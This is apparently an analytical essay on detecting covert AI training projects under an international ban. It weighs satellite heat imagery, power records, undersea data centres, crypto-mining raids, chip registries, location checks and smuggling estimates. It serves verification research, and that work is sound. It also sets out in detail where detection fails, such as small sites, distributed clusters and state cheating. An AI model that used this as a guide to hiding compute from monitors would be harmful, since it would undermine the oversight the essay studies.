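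Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near there, though. A 10-megawatt facility can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers, which are uneconomic below 5 to 10 megawatts. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is suspicious. At one megawatt, facilities instead use chillers of the kind found on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kilowatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

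| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from above | Lawful users with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large towers or chiller plants, unusual for the building's size | Hundreds of data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | At least 10,000 data centres, plus very many mid-sized businesses |

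Aircraft and drones can take pictures with centimetre detail, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they supply their own microwaves. They are useful for following construction or ships in regions where cloud usually blocks optical satellites, but they do not show what a finished building is for.

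Large training runs can increasingly be spread over many small sites, which weakens any method that relies on the size of a single one.

### Heat from above

Infrared cameras might reveal data centres hidden in ordinary-looking buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because AI chips give off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart add that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, while other buildings warm and cool.

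How well a satellite can detect a data centre's heat depends largely on the size of its pixels. The thermal images from Landsat 8, an American government satellite, have pixels about 100 metres across. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels of 3.5 metres. If hot exhaust makes a patch 3.5 metres across appear ten degrees warmer than its surroundings, the patch fills one HotSat-2 pixel and stands out clearly. The same patch raises the average temperature in a Landsat pixel by about a hundredth of a degree.

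SatVu sells its images as a way to see when a data centre starts up. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises monitoring around the clock and in any weather. The round-the-clock claim is reasonable, since heat is visible at night, but the weather claim can't be literally true of a thermal satellite, because cloud blocks infrared. Coverage may improve, as DataCentreNews UK reports that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

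Watching a known site start up is much easier than finding an unknown one in a city. In full sun, a 2,000-square-metre roof receives about two megawatts of sunlight, twice the heat output of a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Night images avoid interference from the sun, but bakeries, laundries and cold stores also give off heat at night. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imagery of data centres to future research, so the case for infrared is still based more on the physics of large sites than on measured detection and false alarm rates for small ones.

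### Electricity records

An electricity company can measure a customer's load without seeing the building. Data centres tend to draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. Few enough customers draw a steady load of 10 megawatts or more that each could be checked individually. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States alone also has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. Factories and large hospitals would add to the number of customers to check.

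Data centres that use less power are much harder to pick out. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and consider that too little to be a useful sign of a secret data centre. A 100-kilowatt data centre would draw about as much power as many ordinary businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment.

Using grid data requires the utility's cooperation, and the data leave out power that a site generates itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state's military can already supply a large facility without the public grid. Grid data are more useful for finding a private group in a country that enforces the ban, and investigators of illegal cryptocurrency mining also rely on them.

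Combining power records with imagery should reduce false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings, and their errors are independent, both will flag only one innocent building in 10,000. But requiring both flags would also miss more covert sites, so two methods that each catch 90% of them would together catch 81%. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, but this is too generous. A cold store's constant refrigeration requires big rooftop chillers and a steady power load, so it is likely to trigger both alarms. Both methods also fail on small covert sites, because less computing uses less power and needs less cooling.

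### Under water

The most explicit calculation of whether anyone could detect a hidden data centre concerns one on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, in 75 to 100 pods of two megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Existing underwater data centres are far smaller. Microsoft ran a 240-kilowatt pod off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial pods off Hainan at a depth of about 35 metres.

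Seawater flowing past the pods carries away their heat. If the current has speed v and the heat mixes through a stream of width w and depth d, then vwd cubic metres of water pass every second. Warming each cubic metre by one degree takes c joules, about four million for seawater. A cluster that gives off P watts therefore warms the stream by

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d).

A cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat would warm the water by 0.3°C, given a current of 0.17 metres a second and a mixing depth of 10 metres. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. Teague and colleagues assumed a narrow cluster and shallow mixing, which make the warming easier to detect, and coastal currents are usually faster than 0.17 metres a second, so they expect the warming to be indistinguishable from natural variation in most places. But in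 calm, shallow water with a drift of only half a centimetre a second, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes little with the water below.

By the same formula, one megawatt with the same geometry would warm the water by 0.0015°C, a two-hundredth of the lower figure for natural variation. But one megawatt needs only a single pod, so the heat could stay in a narrower stream. Teague and colleagues allow 15 to 30 metres between pods, and in a stream 15 metres wide the warming would be 0.01°C, still a thirtieth of the lower figure. A satellite with 100-metre pixels would record an average warming of only 0.0015°C, because the stream fills 15% of the pixel's width. HotSat-2 has much finer pixels, but it lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for water vapour in the air.

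A monitor could average many images, as with the electricity meters. With natural variation of 0.3°C, and again requiring a signal 8.7 times the variation left after averaging, detecting a warming of 0.3°C would take 76 independent images. Landsat 8 passes over each place every 16 days, so collecting them would take more than three years even if the sky were always clear. Detecting a warming of 0.0015°C would take about three million images. Both image counts assume that no natural feature keeps one patch of sea permanently warmer than the next.

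Researchers have used satellites to track warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and discharges its heat at the surface from a single point.

Sound travels farther than heat underwater. The transformers in the pods would hum at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues put the hum's combined strength at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, measured at one metre. The sound weakens by about 15 log₁₀ r decibels over r metres, and a sensor needs around 75 decibels to pick it out from shipping noise, which gives a range of 3 to 60 kilometres. Shallow seabeds absorb more sound than the formula allows for, so Teague and colleagues narrow the range to roughly 5 to 20 kilometres. Since a country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from shore, the sensor would probably have to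 be inside it.

A single pod would be 19 to 20 decibels quieter than the whole cluster, so the same formula gives it a detection range between about 160 metres and 3 kilometres, before any allowance for the seabed. Hearing a hum would not identify its source, because ships, pumping stations and offshore platforms produce energy at the same frequencies, and one offshore wind turbine can be louder than the entire imagined cluster. To confirm a suspicion, the monitor would probably need to send an underwater vehicle with sonar, which a treaty would have to permit.

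The cluster would be much easier to detect while people were building or repairing it. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. Radar satellites can spot such a ship even when it has switched off its tracking signal. Few shipyards can make the pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those shipyards too. None of this helps if the cluster was fully installed before monitoring began.

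An undersea data centre would still need repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the work was interrupted every three hours on average. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. Operators can route work around some faults, but others require somebody to unplug and reseat a connector by hand, so Teague and colleagues expect ships to visit regularly. They think a secret training cluster is less likely to be on the seabed than on land. This argument is weaker for small projects, since Microsoft's pod of 864 servers ran for two years without being opened.

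### Inspection and the case for tracking chips

An inspector inside the building can answer most of the questions that satellites and meters leave open by counting the chips, checking their identifiers and comparing the power they should use with what the site draws. Scher and Thiergart think that inspections of declared data centres could start within a year if governments wanted them badly enough. Inspectors need to know where an undeclared data centre is before they can visit it. Ground sensors for vibration, sound or radio emissions can help confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site, but Koopmanschap and Barten rule them out as a way to search because the sensors have to be close to the target.

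Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both optical and infrared satellites as "high" and say they could be put to use in less than a year. The rating means that no major technical obstacle prevents deployment, given political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. It does not measure how many secret sites the satellites would find, and Scher and Thiergart are pessimistic about that. They think searching for data centres might work if only those with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, but that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and satellite images are unlikely to show which ones do. They would therefore rely mainly on tracking the chips through registries that begin at the factory, and search for buildings as a supplement.

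*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also gives imagery a minor role. Its six main layers of verification are security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It lists satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" supplements, even though it considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

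## What happened when authorities hunted small illegal power users?

Police and electricity companies have years of practice at searching ordinary buildings for small operations that use a lot of power, such as illegal cryptocurrency mines and indoor cannabis farms.

Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to a covert AI project because it is also computing. Specialised machines guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer earns bitcoins. Analysts measure the rate of guessing in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses. A common machine makes about 100 trillion guesses a second and draws about 3.3 kilowatts, so one EH/s takes about 10,000 machines and 33 megawatts. The machines can't train AI, though. They also barely need to communicate with one another, so a miner can split them among any number of buildings.

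### China's ban

Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China had 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2021, just before the government began closing mines. Their later figures, published in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), show the country's reported share falling to zero in July and August, then rebounding to 22% in September, when the government made the ban a blanket one (Forkast, 2022). The reported share was 21% in January 2022, although *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) had reported in October that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining in China.

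The figure of zero for China was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge figures rest on locations reported by mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work, and a miner can make a machine appear to be in another country. Germany had 3% of reported mining and Ireland 2%, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either. They also doubted that anyone could have found hidden premises for 30 EH/s, or about 300,000 machines, within a month. More probably, many Chinese miners had kept mining and disguised their locations until they felt safer.

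Still, the ban did shut down many machines. The whole network's computing power, which doesn't depend on where miners claim to be, fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021. By December it was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, largely because miners had moved abroad.

More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, part of a company that sells services to miners. It combines pool data, machine sales and firmware use (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1%, or 145 EH/s, in late 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2%, or 115 EH/s, in June 2026. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15% to 20% in a November 2025 news story carried by LexisNexis (2025).

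Producing 115 EH/s would take more than a million machines of the common type and 3.8 gigawatts of power. The newest models would need about half as much power. So five years into the ban, miners in China were probably using two to four times as much electricity as the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Philpot credits enforcement in Xinjiang for an 8% fall over the past year, but the price of Bitcoin had also halved since October 2025, and miners in most countries were switching off unprofitable machines.

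### Raids in Malaysia and Iran

Malaysia keeps better records of what its searches find. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the state electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises stealing power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, and lost 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to them. Police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid, which would draw roughly 80 kilowatts, a little less than a facility with 100 H100-equivalents.

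The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how authorities use drones to detect unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, while officers on the ground carry sensors that pick up irregular power use. Some neighbours also helped by complaining about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the roar of their machines. One large operation moved into a nearly empty shopping mall in early 2022 and had left by early 2025, but only after a video of it went viral on TikTok.

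These records allow a rough estimate of a site's yearly discovery rate. Philpot estimates that all mining in Malaysia totals about 6 EH/s, or 60,000 machines. Police seized about 17,000 machines a year, so if every machine was illegal, each had a discovery rate of roughly 0.3 a year. Tenaga Nasional found about 2,400 premises a year, many more than the police raided. If those premises averaged 25 machines, as the raided ones did, the rate was about one a year.

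The value of the stolen power supports the higher figure. It averages 330,000 ringgit per site, and at an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, an 80-kilowatt mine would take eleven months to use power worth that much. None of these inputs is precise. Some Malaysian mining is also legal, so the true rate for illegal sites would be higher.

At the discovery rate Malaysia seems to achieve, 0.3 to 1 a year, a monitor would catch between 26% and 63% of projects that last a year, and between 7% and 22% of those that last three months. Catching 99.99% of one-year projects would take a rate of 9.2 a year, roughly nine to thirty times as high. Police do find some sites quickly. In July 2026 police in Johor raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for only about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026).

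Iran has searched for cryptocurrency miners because they worsen its power shortages. In 2024 the state grid company, Tavanir, offered people about $20 for each unlicensed machine they reported. During the war with Israel in June 2025, the government cut off most of the country's internet access, which miners need. Tavanir's head, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, said afterwards that demand had dropped by 2,400 megawatts because more than 900,000 illegal machines had gone offline.

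If he was right, the searches had missed an enormous number of machines. But Philpot's figures put all Iranian mining at about 7 EH/s in mid-2025, the output of only 70,000 machines of the common type. Older machines make fewer guesses, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the official number is probably much too high, because a war closes offices and factories as well as mines. Either way, the authorities did not know how many machines they were looking for.

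War, rather than enforcement, seems to have caused the later collapse of mining in Iran. Philpot estimates that mining there had fallen to about 2 EH/s by mid-2026 and attributes this to American and Israeli strikes on military and energy sites that February, which left the grid too unstable for mining. The Cambridge researchers had recorded an earlier fall in Iran's share of world mining, from 3.1% in August 2021 to 0.1% the following January, but those figures have the same weakness as the Chinese ones.

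### From meter readings to a visit

Tenaga Nasional now also monitors smart meters and keeps a database of suspects, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). A smart meter records a customer's electricity use every 15 or 30 minutes instead of once a month. The readings over a day or a week form a load profile. A house's profile usually peaks in the morning and evening, while a crypto mine's is flat, like a data centre's.

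Software compares each profile with the customer's own past and with the profiles of similar customers, then computes an anomaly score from the differences. A simple version measures how many standard deviations the customer's usage is from the predicted level. More elaborate versions are trained on data from customers whom inspectors have already caught. The company sends inspectors to the customers with the highest scores, and their findings help train the next version.

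Thieves who bypass the meter also create a gap between the power supplied and the power metered. Suppose a transformer supplies 300 kilowatts to a street, the customers' meters add up to 210, and the cables should lose about 15. That leaves about 75 kilowatts unaccounted for, roughly the draw of 23 mining machines. Thieves can't avoid this check by changing their equipment, but it doesn't detect customers who pay for all their power, whatever they use it for.

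Tenaga Nasional was also the subject of one of the better-known field tests of such software. In *Nontechnical Loss Detection for Metered Customers in Power Utility Using Support Vector Machines* (2010), Nagi and colleagues trained a classifier on customers' past consumption and used it to choose whom to inspect in three Malaysian towns. They reported that the share of inspections that find fraud would rise from 3% to 60%. In a 2011 follow-up, they added rules written by experienced staff, and the share reached 72%.

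This avoids a great many wasted visits, but the hit rate doesn't measure the share of thieves caught. If 10,000 of a company's million customers steal power and it makes 1,000 visits with a 60% hit rate, it catches 600 thieves and misses 94% of them. High hit rates also depend on thieves being fairly common, which covert projects would not be.

### Cannabis and the thermal imager

Indoor cannabis growers traditionally used lamps of about 1,000 watts each, so a room with ten of them drew as much power as eight average households. When the plants are flowering, growers usually keep the lamps on for twelve hours and off for twelve, so their power use alternates between long, steady highs and lows, a pattern few households share.

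Some governments have searched for growers by total consumption alone. A 2006 law in British Columbia let municipalities obtain a list of homes that used more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day, about three times the typical amount. That is an average of 3.9 kilowatts, about as much as three H100 chips use with their supporting equipment. Hot tubs and electric heating can also put a home on such a list, so inspectors had to enter homes to find the cause of the high use. In 2010 the province's court of appeal ruled that they needed a warrant to do so.

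In the best-known US case, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his home, part of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, they pointed a thermal imager at it from a car across the street. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the roof over the garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the house, and much warmer than the neighbours' homes. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants inside.

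In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the government argued that the thermal imager had revealed nothing private because it had shown only that some outside surfaces were warm. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the government is carrying out a search, and normally needs a warrant, when it uses a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. He noted that even a crude heat reading might reveal when somebody takes a nightly sauna. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the heat had already left the house and that anyone on the street might notice it when snow melts faster on one roof than on the next.

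Police need some reason for suspicion to get a warrant, so after *Kyllo* an American monitor could use an imager to check a suspected home but could not scan a whole city's homes to find suspects. Commercial buildings have weaker protection. In 2018, a federal appeals court extended the reasoning to smart meters in a case about Naperville, Illinois. It held that readings taken every 15 minutes are a search, but a reasonable one, because the city was using them to run its grid and not to prosecute people. A country that took a ban seriously enough could change these rules. It would then have the practical problem of picking out suspects from a whole city, which the agents in Oregon avoided because informants and electricity bills had already led them to one house.

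### A project that pays its bills

The Malaysian figures count premises that stole power, and mining there is legal for anyone who pays their electricity bills and taxes. Theft makes a site much easier to find because it creates a shortfall that the power company wants to explain.

Miners steal electricity because it makes up most of their costs. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reported that the Johor mine earned between 25,200 and 31,500 Singapore dollars in its month of operation. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, power for its 71 machines would have cost about 26,000 Singapore dollars, so an operator who paid for it would have made little or no profit. Somebody developing a banned technology doesn't have this reason to steal. Malaysia's discovery rate therefore probably overstates the chance of finding a project that pays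 for its electricity.

China is a better guide in this respect because its ban covers miners who pay for their power, but enforcement has been uneven. Miners told Reuters, in a story reprinted by GulfBase (2025), that they were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data centre boom in energy-rich provinces. Four years after the ban, TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported only rumours of police raids there. A government that feared for its survival would surely try harder than one worried about financial stability and energy use, so the million or so machines in China are better evidence of official priorities than of what a determined search could find. Governments may also exempt themselves. Mining in Venezuela grew by about 20% in the second quarter of 2026 even as the country reaffirmed a total ban, which Philpot explains by saying that the state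 itself does most of the mining.

The large number of illegal miners has both helped and hindered the authorities. Inspectors and software have learned what a mine looks like from thousands of past cases, whereas a monitor looking for the first covert AI project would have no examples to learn from. But Tenaga Nasional was finding almost seven sites a day and could not investigate each one at length. A monitor with only a few suspects could spend far more on each.

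Profit also has mixed effects. A miner has to keep machines running for months to recover their cost, which gives the authorities time to find them, while a covert project that needed only one success could stop once it succeeded. On the other hand, miners can treat raids as a business expense. They keep the coins they have already earned, and the 629 arrests reported in The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) amount to only about one for every five Malaysian raids. A raid halfway through a training run could wipe out the developers' progress unless they had saved a copy elsewhere. The developers would also need scarcer chips than a miner does, faster connections between those chips, and people with rarer skills.

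Police records contain only the cases police discovered, and for most kinds of crime nobody knows how many they missed. Bitcoin mining is a partial exception, because the network's total computing power is public and analysts can try to divide it among countries. Outsiders learned this way that mining in China had survived the ban. A covert AI project would not add to any public total, so a monitor that had found no projects could not use such a figure to check whether it had missed any.

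## Can tracking chips do what searching for buildings cannot?

Chip makers know how many processors they produce, so a monitor that started counting at the factory would have a total to check against, which investigators hunting Bitcoin mines never had. Each AI chip would then be at a known address, destroyed in front of a witness, or missing. A missing chip would be a reason for suspicion even if satellites and electricity meters showed nothing unusual.

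### Few factories, many chips

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that computing power is easier to control than AI's other main ingredients, data and algorithms, because it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it) and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. A chip can only be in one place, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm at almost no cost.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Only a few factories can make them, run by firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. One machine costs $350 million and travels in 13 truck-sized containers, according to The Republic of Agora (2024), and it needs a lot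 of support from its maker after the sale. Nvidia's H100 chip costs roughly $40,000, fits in a shoe box and needs almost no support. Counting chips before they leave the factory is therefore much easier than finding them afterwards.

### From the factory to the shredder

A registry would start by giving each finished chip a serial number and a secret key, stored in the chip, with which it can sign messages. The think tank IAPS recommended a chip registry to American policymakers as a defence against smuggling. At every sale or transfer, the buyer and seller would both report the serial numbers, and the registrar would record the new owner and address only if the reports matched. When a chip wore out, an inspector would watch its destruction and close the record. At any time, the number of chips that an owner has should equal

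opening stock + chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed.

If the numbers agree, the owner has all the chips it should have, but the count doesn't show what they are being used for. The calculation also assumes the factory's own count is right. Some chips on every silicon wafer are defective. If a factory starts a million chips and its auditors know the share that works only to within one percentage point, 10,000 good chips could leave as scrap without the auditors noticing. To catch this, the auditors would have to count the defective chips too.

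Such a comparison can reveal large gaps, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. News reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's survey of the company's sites found about 86,000. A registrar would have demanded an explanation well before the gap reached 50,000, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the missing chips to China.

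### Timing a reply

A location check can test whether a chip is roughly where the registry says it is, without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = c(t − p)/2,

where c is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, and p is the least time the chip needs to sign. Even with p set to zero, a reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore could not get a reply from there in less than 13 milliseconds.

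An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near the server but never that it is far away. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the direct route, so even honest owners will fail the check unless a server is fairly close by. The proof also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

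Location checks are better at detecting moves between countries than moves within a city. An uncertainty of a tenth of a millisecond in the reply time corresponds to 15 kilometres, which covers much of a large city. That is precise enough for export controls, which depend on what country a chip is in. But under a worldwide ban, a covert project might be only a few streets from the chip's registered address, and a location check could miss the move.

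### Permits and visits

A chip that stops replying may be stolen, broken or just offline. Expiring licences would eventually disable it unless its owner passed a location check or an inspection. The chip would run only while it held a current licence signed by the licensing authority. A licence doesn't show where a chip is or what it is computing, but it limits how long a diverted chip remains useful. Licensing works only if the owner can't tamper with the chip's clock and nobody steals the authority's signing key. Adding licences to chips already in use would be difficult because, as Scher and colleagues point out, owners could decline to update the firmware.

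Inspectors can visit a site to confirm that its chips are there. If they stay or install equipment, they can also establish what the chips are being used for. They don't need to look at every chip to notice a large theft. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are missing, an inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 are missing, the inspector has to check about 17,000 chips to have the same chance.

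A single inspection does not always prevent smuggling, because it shows only that the chips were there that day. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, yet those chips are on Epoch AI's list of reported smuggling cases.

Most of this system did not exist in late 2026. Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from signal delays. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips, and supporters were still urging Congress to pass it in 2026. The think tank IFP recommended that the US government keep track of sales of American chips and use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, which suggests the work was still preliminary. Actual policy was looser than these proposals. In June, the Commerce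 Department let firms that had bought controlled chips without a licence keep using them until further notice, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The department's guidance mentioned no new duty for chip makers to check that their orders weren't reaching Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

### A limit of sixteen chips

A treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would put the world's AI chips under this kind of control. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. Many recent models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

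Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power data, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report their own use. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary scheme because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject the cheaper option of tracking only new chips and letting the old ones become a shrinking share of the total, because they think the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

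If 16 H100s ran at half their maximum speed, they would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Eight-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, could halve those times. Without it, reaching 10²⁴ within a year would take 64 chips, or four clusters that are each within the limit. If expiring licences made every diverted chip stop working after 30 days, a violator would need about 770 chips to reach 10²⁴.

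*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by the treaty's designers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers whether somebody might link many small clusters into one. It argues that the initial round-up would leave few chips to work with, that inspectors could visit sites at random or on suspicion, and that some of the technicians would reveal the operation. These arguments are persuasive for the network it describes, which has tens of thousands of sites, but much less so for four sites that a few people could look after.

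It is uncertain whether four sites would matter. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, which is why they chose a low limit. Their treaty focuses on training and leaves people free to run existing models. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, they write, governments would need more invasive controls on its use, and 16 chips might then be too many.

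### How many chips have leaked

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two methods, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China. The first method starts with indictments and news reports about missing chips. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The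 researchers discount the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scale it up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000.

The second method starts with sellers in China, where reporters found 70 to 100 vendors offering restricted chips. The researchers multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, and a wider range in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). They then added an allowance for buyers who deal directly with smugglers, for a total of about 700,000 chips. The researchers note that averaging the results of the two methods narrows the range. The narrowed range is probably somewhat too narrow, because both methods rely on the same news stories.

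Documented cases amount to about 45% of the median estimate, nearly all of the low estimate and less than a fifth of the high one. Some of the documented chips may not have arrived, so the share of smuggling that has come to light may be lower. For the first method, the researchers assumed that about 25% of smuggling had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80% in their main text and 10% to 60% in a note. They based this on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Because the 25% is an input to the estimate, citing the estimate as evidence that three-quarters of smuggling goes undetected would be circular. The second method doesn't use that assumption, and its higher total suggests that more than half of the smuggled chips went undetected.

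Even the documented cases would mostly count as enforcement failures under a ban. The list leaves out diversions that are known to have failed, so it consists mainly of chips that investigators think got through. One arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, which makes the detection rate look better than the interception rate.

Other estimates are similarly uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It reports that Chinese sellers use foreign shell companies and false labels, and that several of them found restricted chips easy to get. Epoch AI built its second method on the CNAS model, so the broad agreement between their estimates is only weak confirmation.

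Trade records alone reveal little. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about 0.5 per cent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the real volume, because it used six months of government records and included only shipments whose documents mentioned the chips.

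### If both sides enforced the rules

Defenders of chip tracking can fairly reply that export controls are a poor test of it. The United States restricts what its companies sell, but reselling the chips inside China is legal, and Chinese authorities have no reason to help stop it. Under a treaty like the one in *Plan A*, both governments would put auditors in the factories. Chips could go only to licensed customers, so the vendors who now advertise to reporters would be breaking Chinese law.

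This reply is strong when the smuggler is a company or a criminal, but weaker when the government itself is cheating, because that government also controls the police and customs. The smuggling figures don't measure this kind of cheating, since a government could divert chips it bought legally or made in its own factories. Driving the open market underground would also remove the evidence that Epoch AI's second method relies on.

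The covert-project supplement to *Plan A* supposes that China cheats on a deal with the United States by diverting chips, starting a year before the deal takes effect, and that both countries act competently. With 80% confidence, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million.

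The reasoning is that most AI chips are in enormous data centres, and the makers' customer records should lead investigators to most of the rest. With a year before the audits start, a cheat has only limited time to build up a hidden stock. But governments could see a permanent ban coming more than a year ahead, and a cheat with more time could presumably hide more. The phrase "unambiguous evidence" also leaves room for suspicious gaps in the records, and the United States would have to decide whether to act on them.

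The planners consider the range uncertain, and members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects. The 1.5 million figure is also the stock before any of it is detected. By 2040 in the scenario, the planners are very confident that no covert project exists, because of better technology such as lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing private data. Even without those tools, they think the United States would very likely discover a hidden project of roughly half a million H100-equivalents, though they are less sure of this.

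The planners can tolerate such a large hidden stock because, in the scenario, lawful developers keep adding chips under inspection, so a covert project falls behind. Their best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power would make the final acceleration of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. They also expect better algorithms to spread to covert projects, so they want lawful progress to come mainly from more chips.

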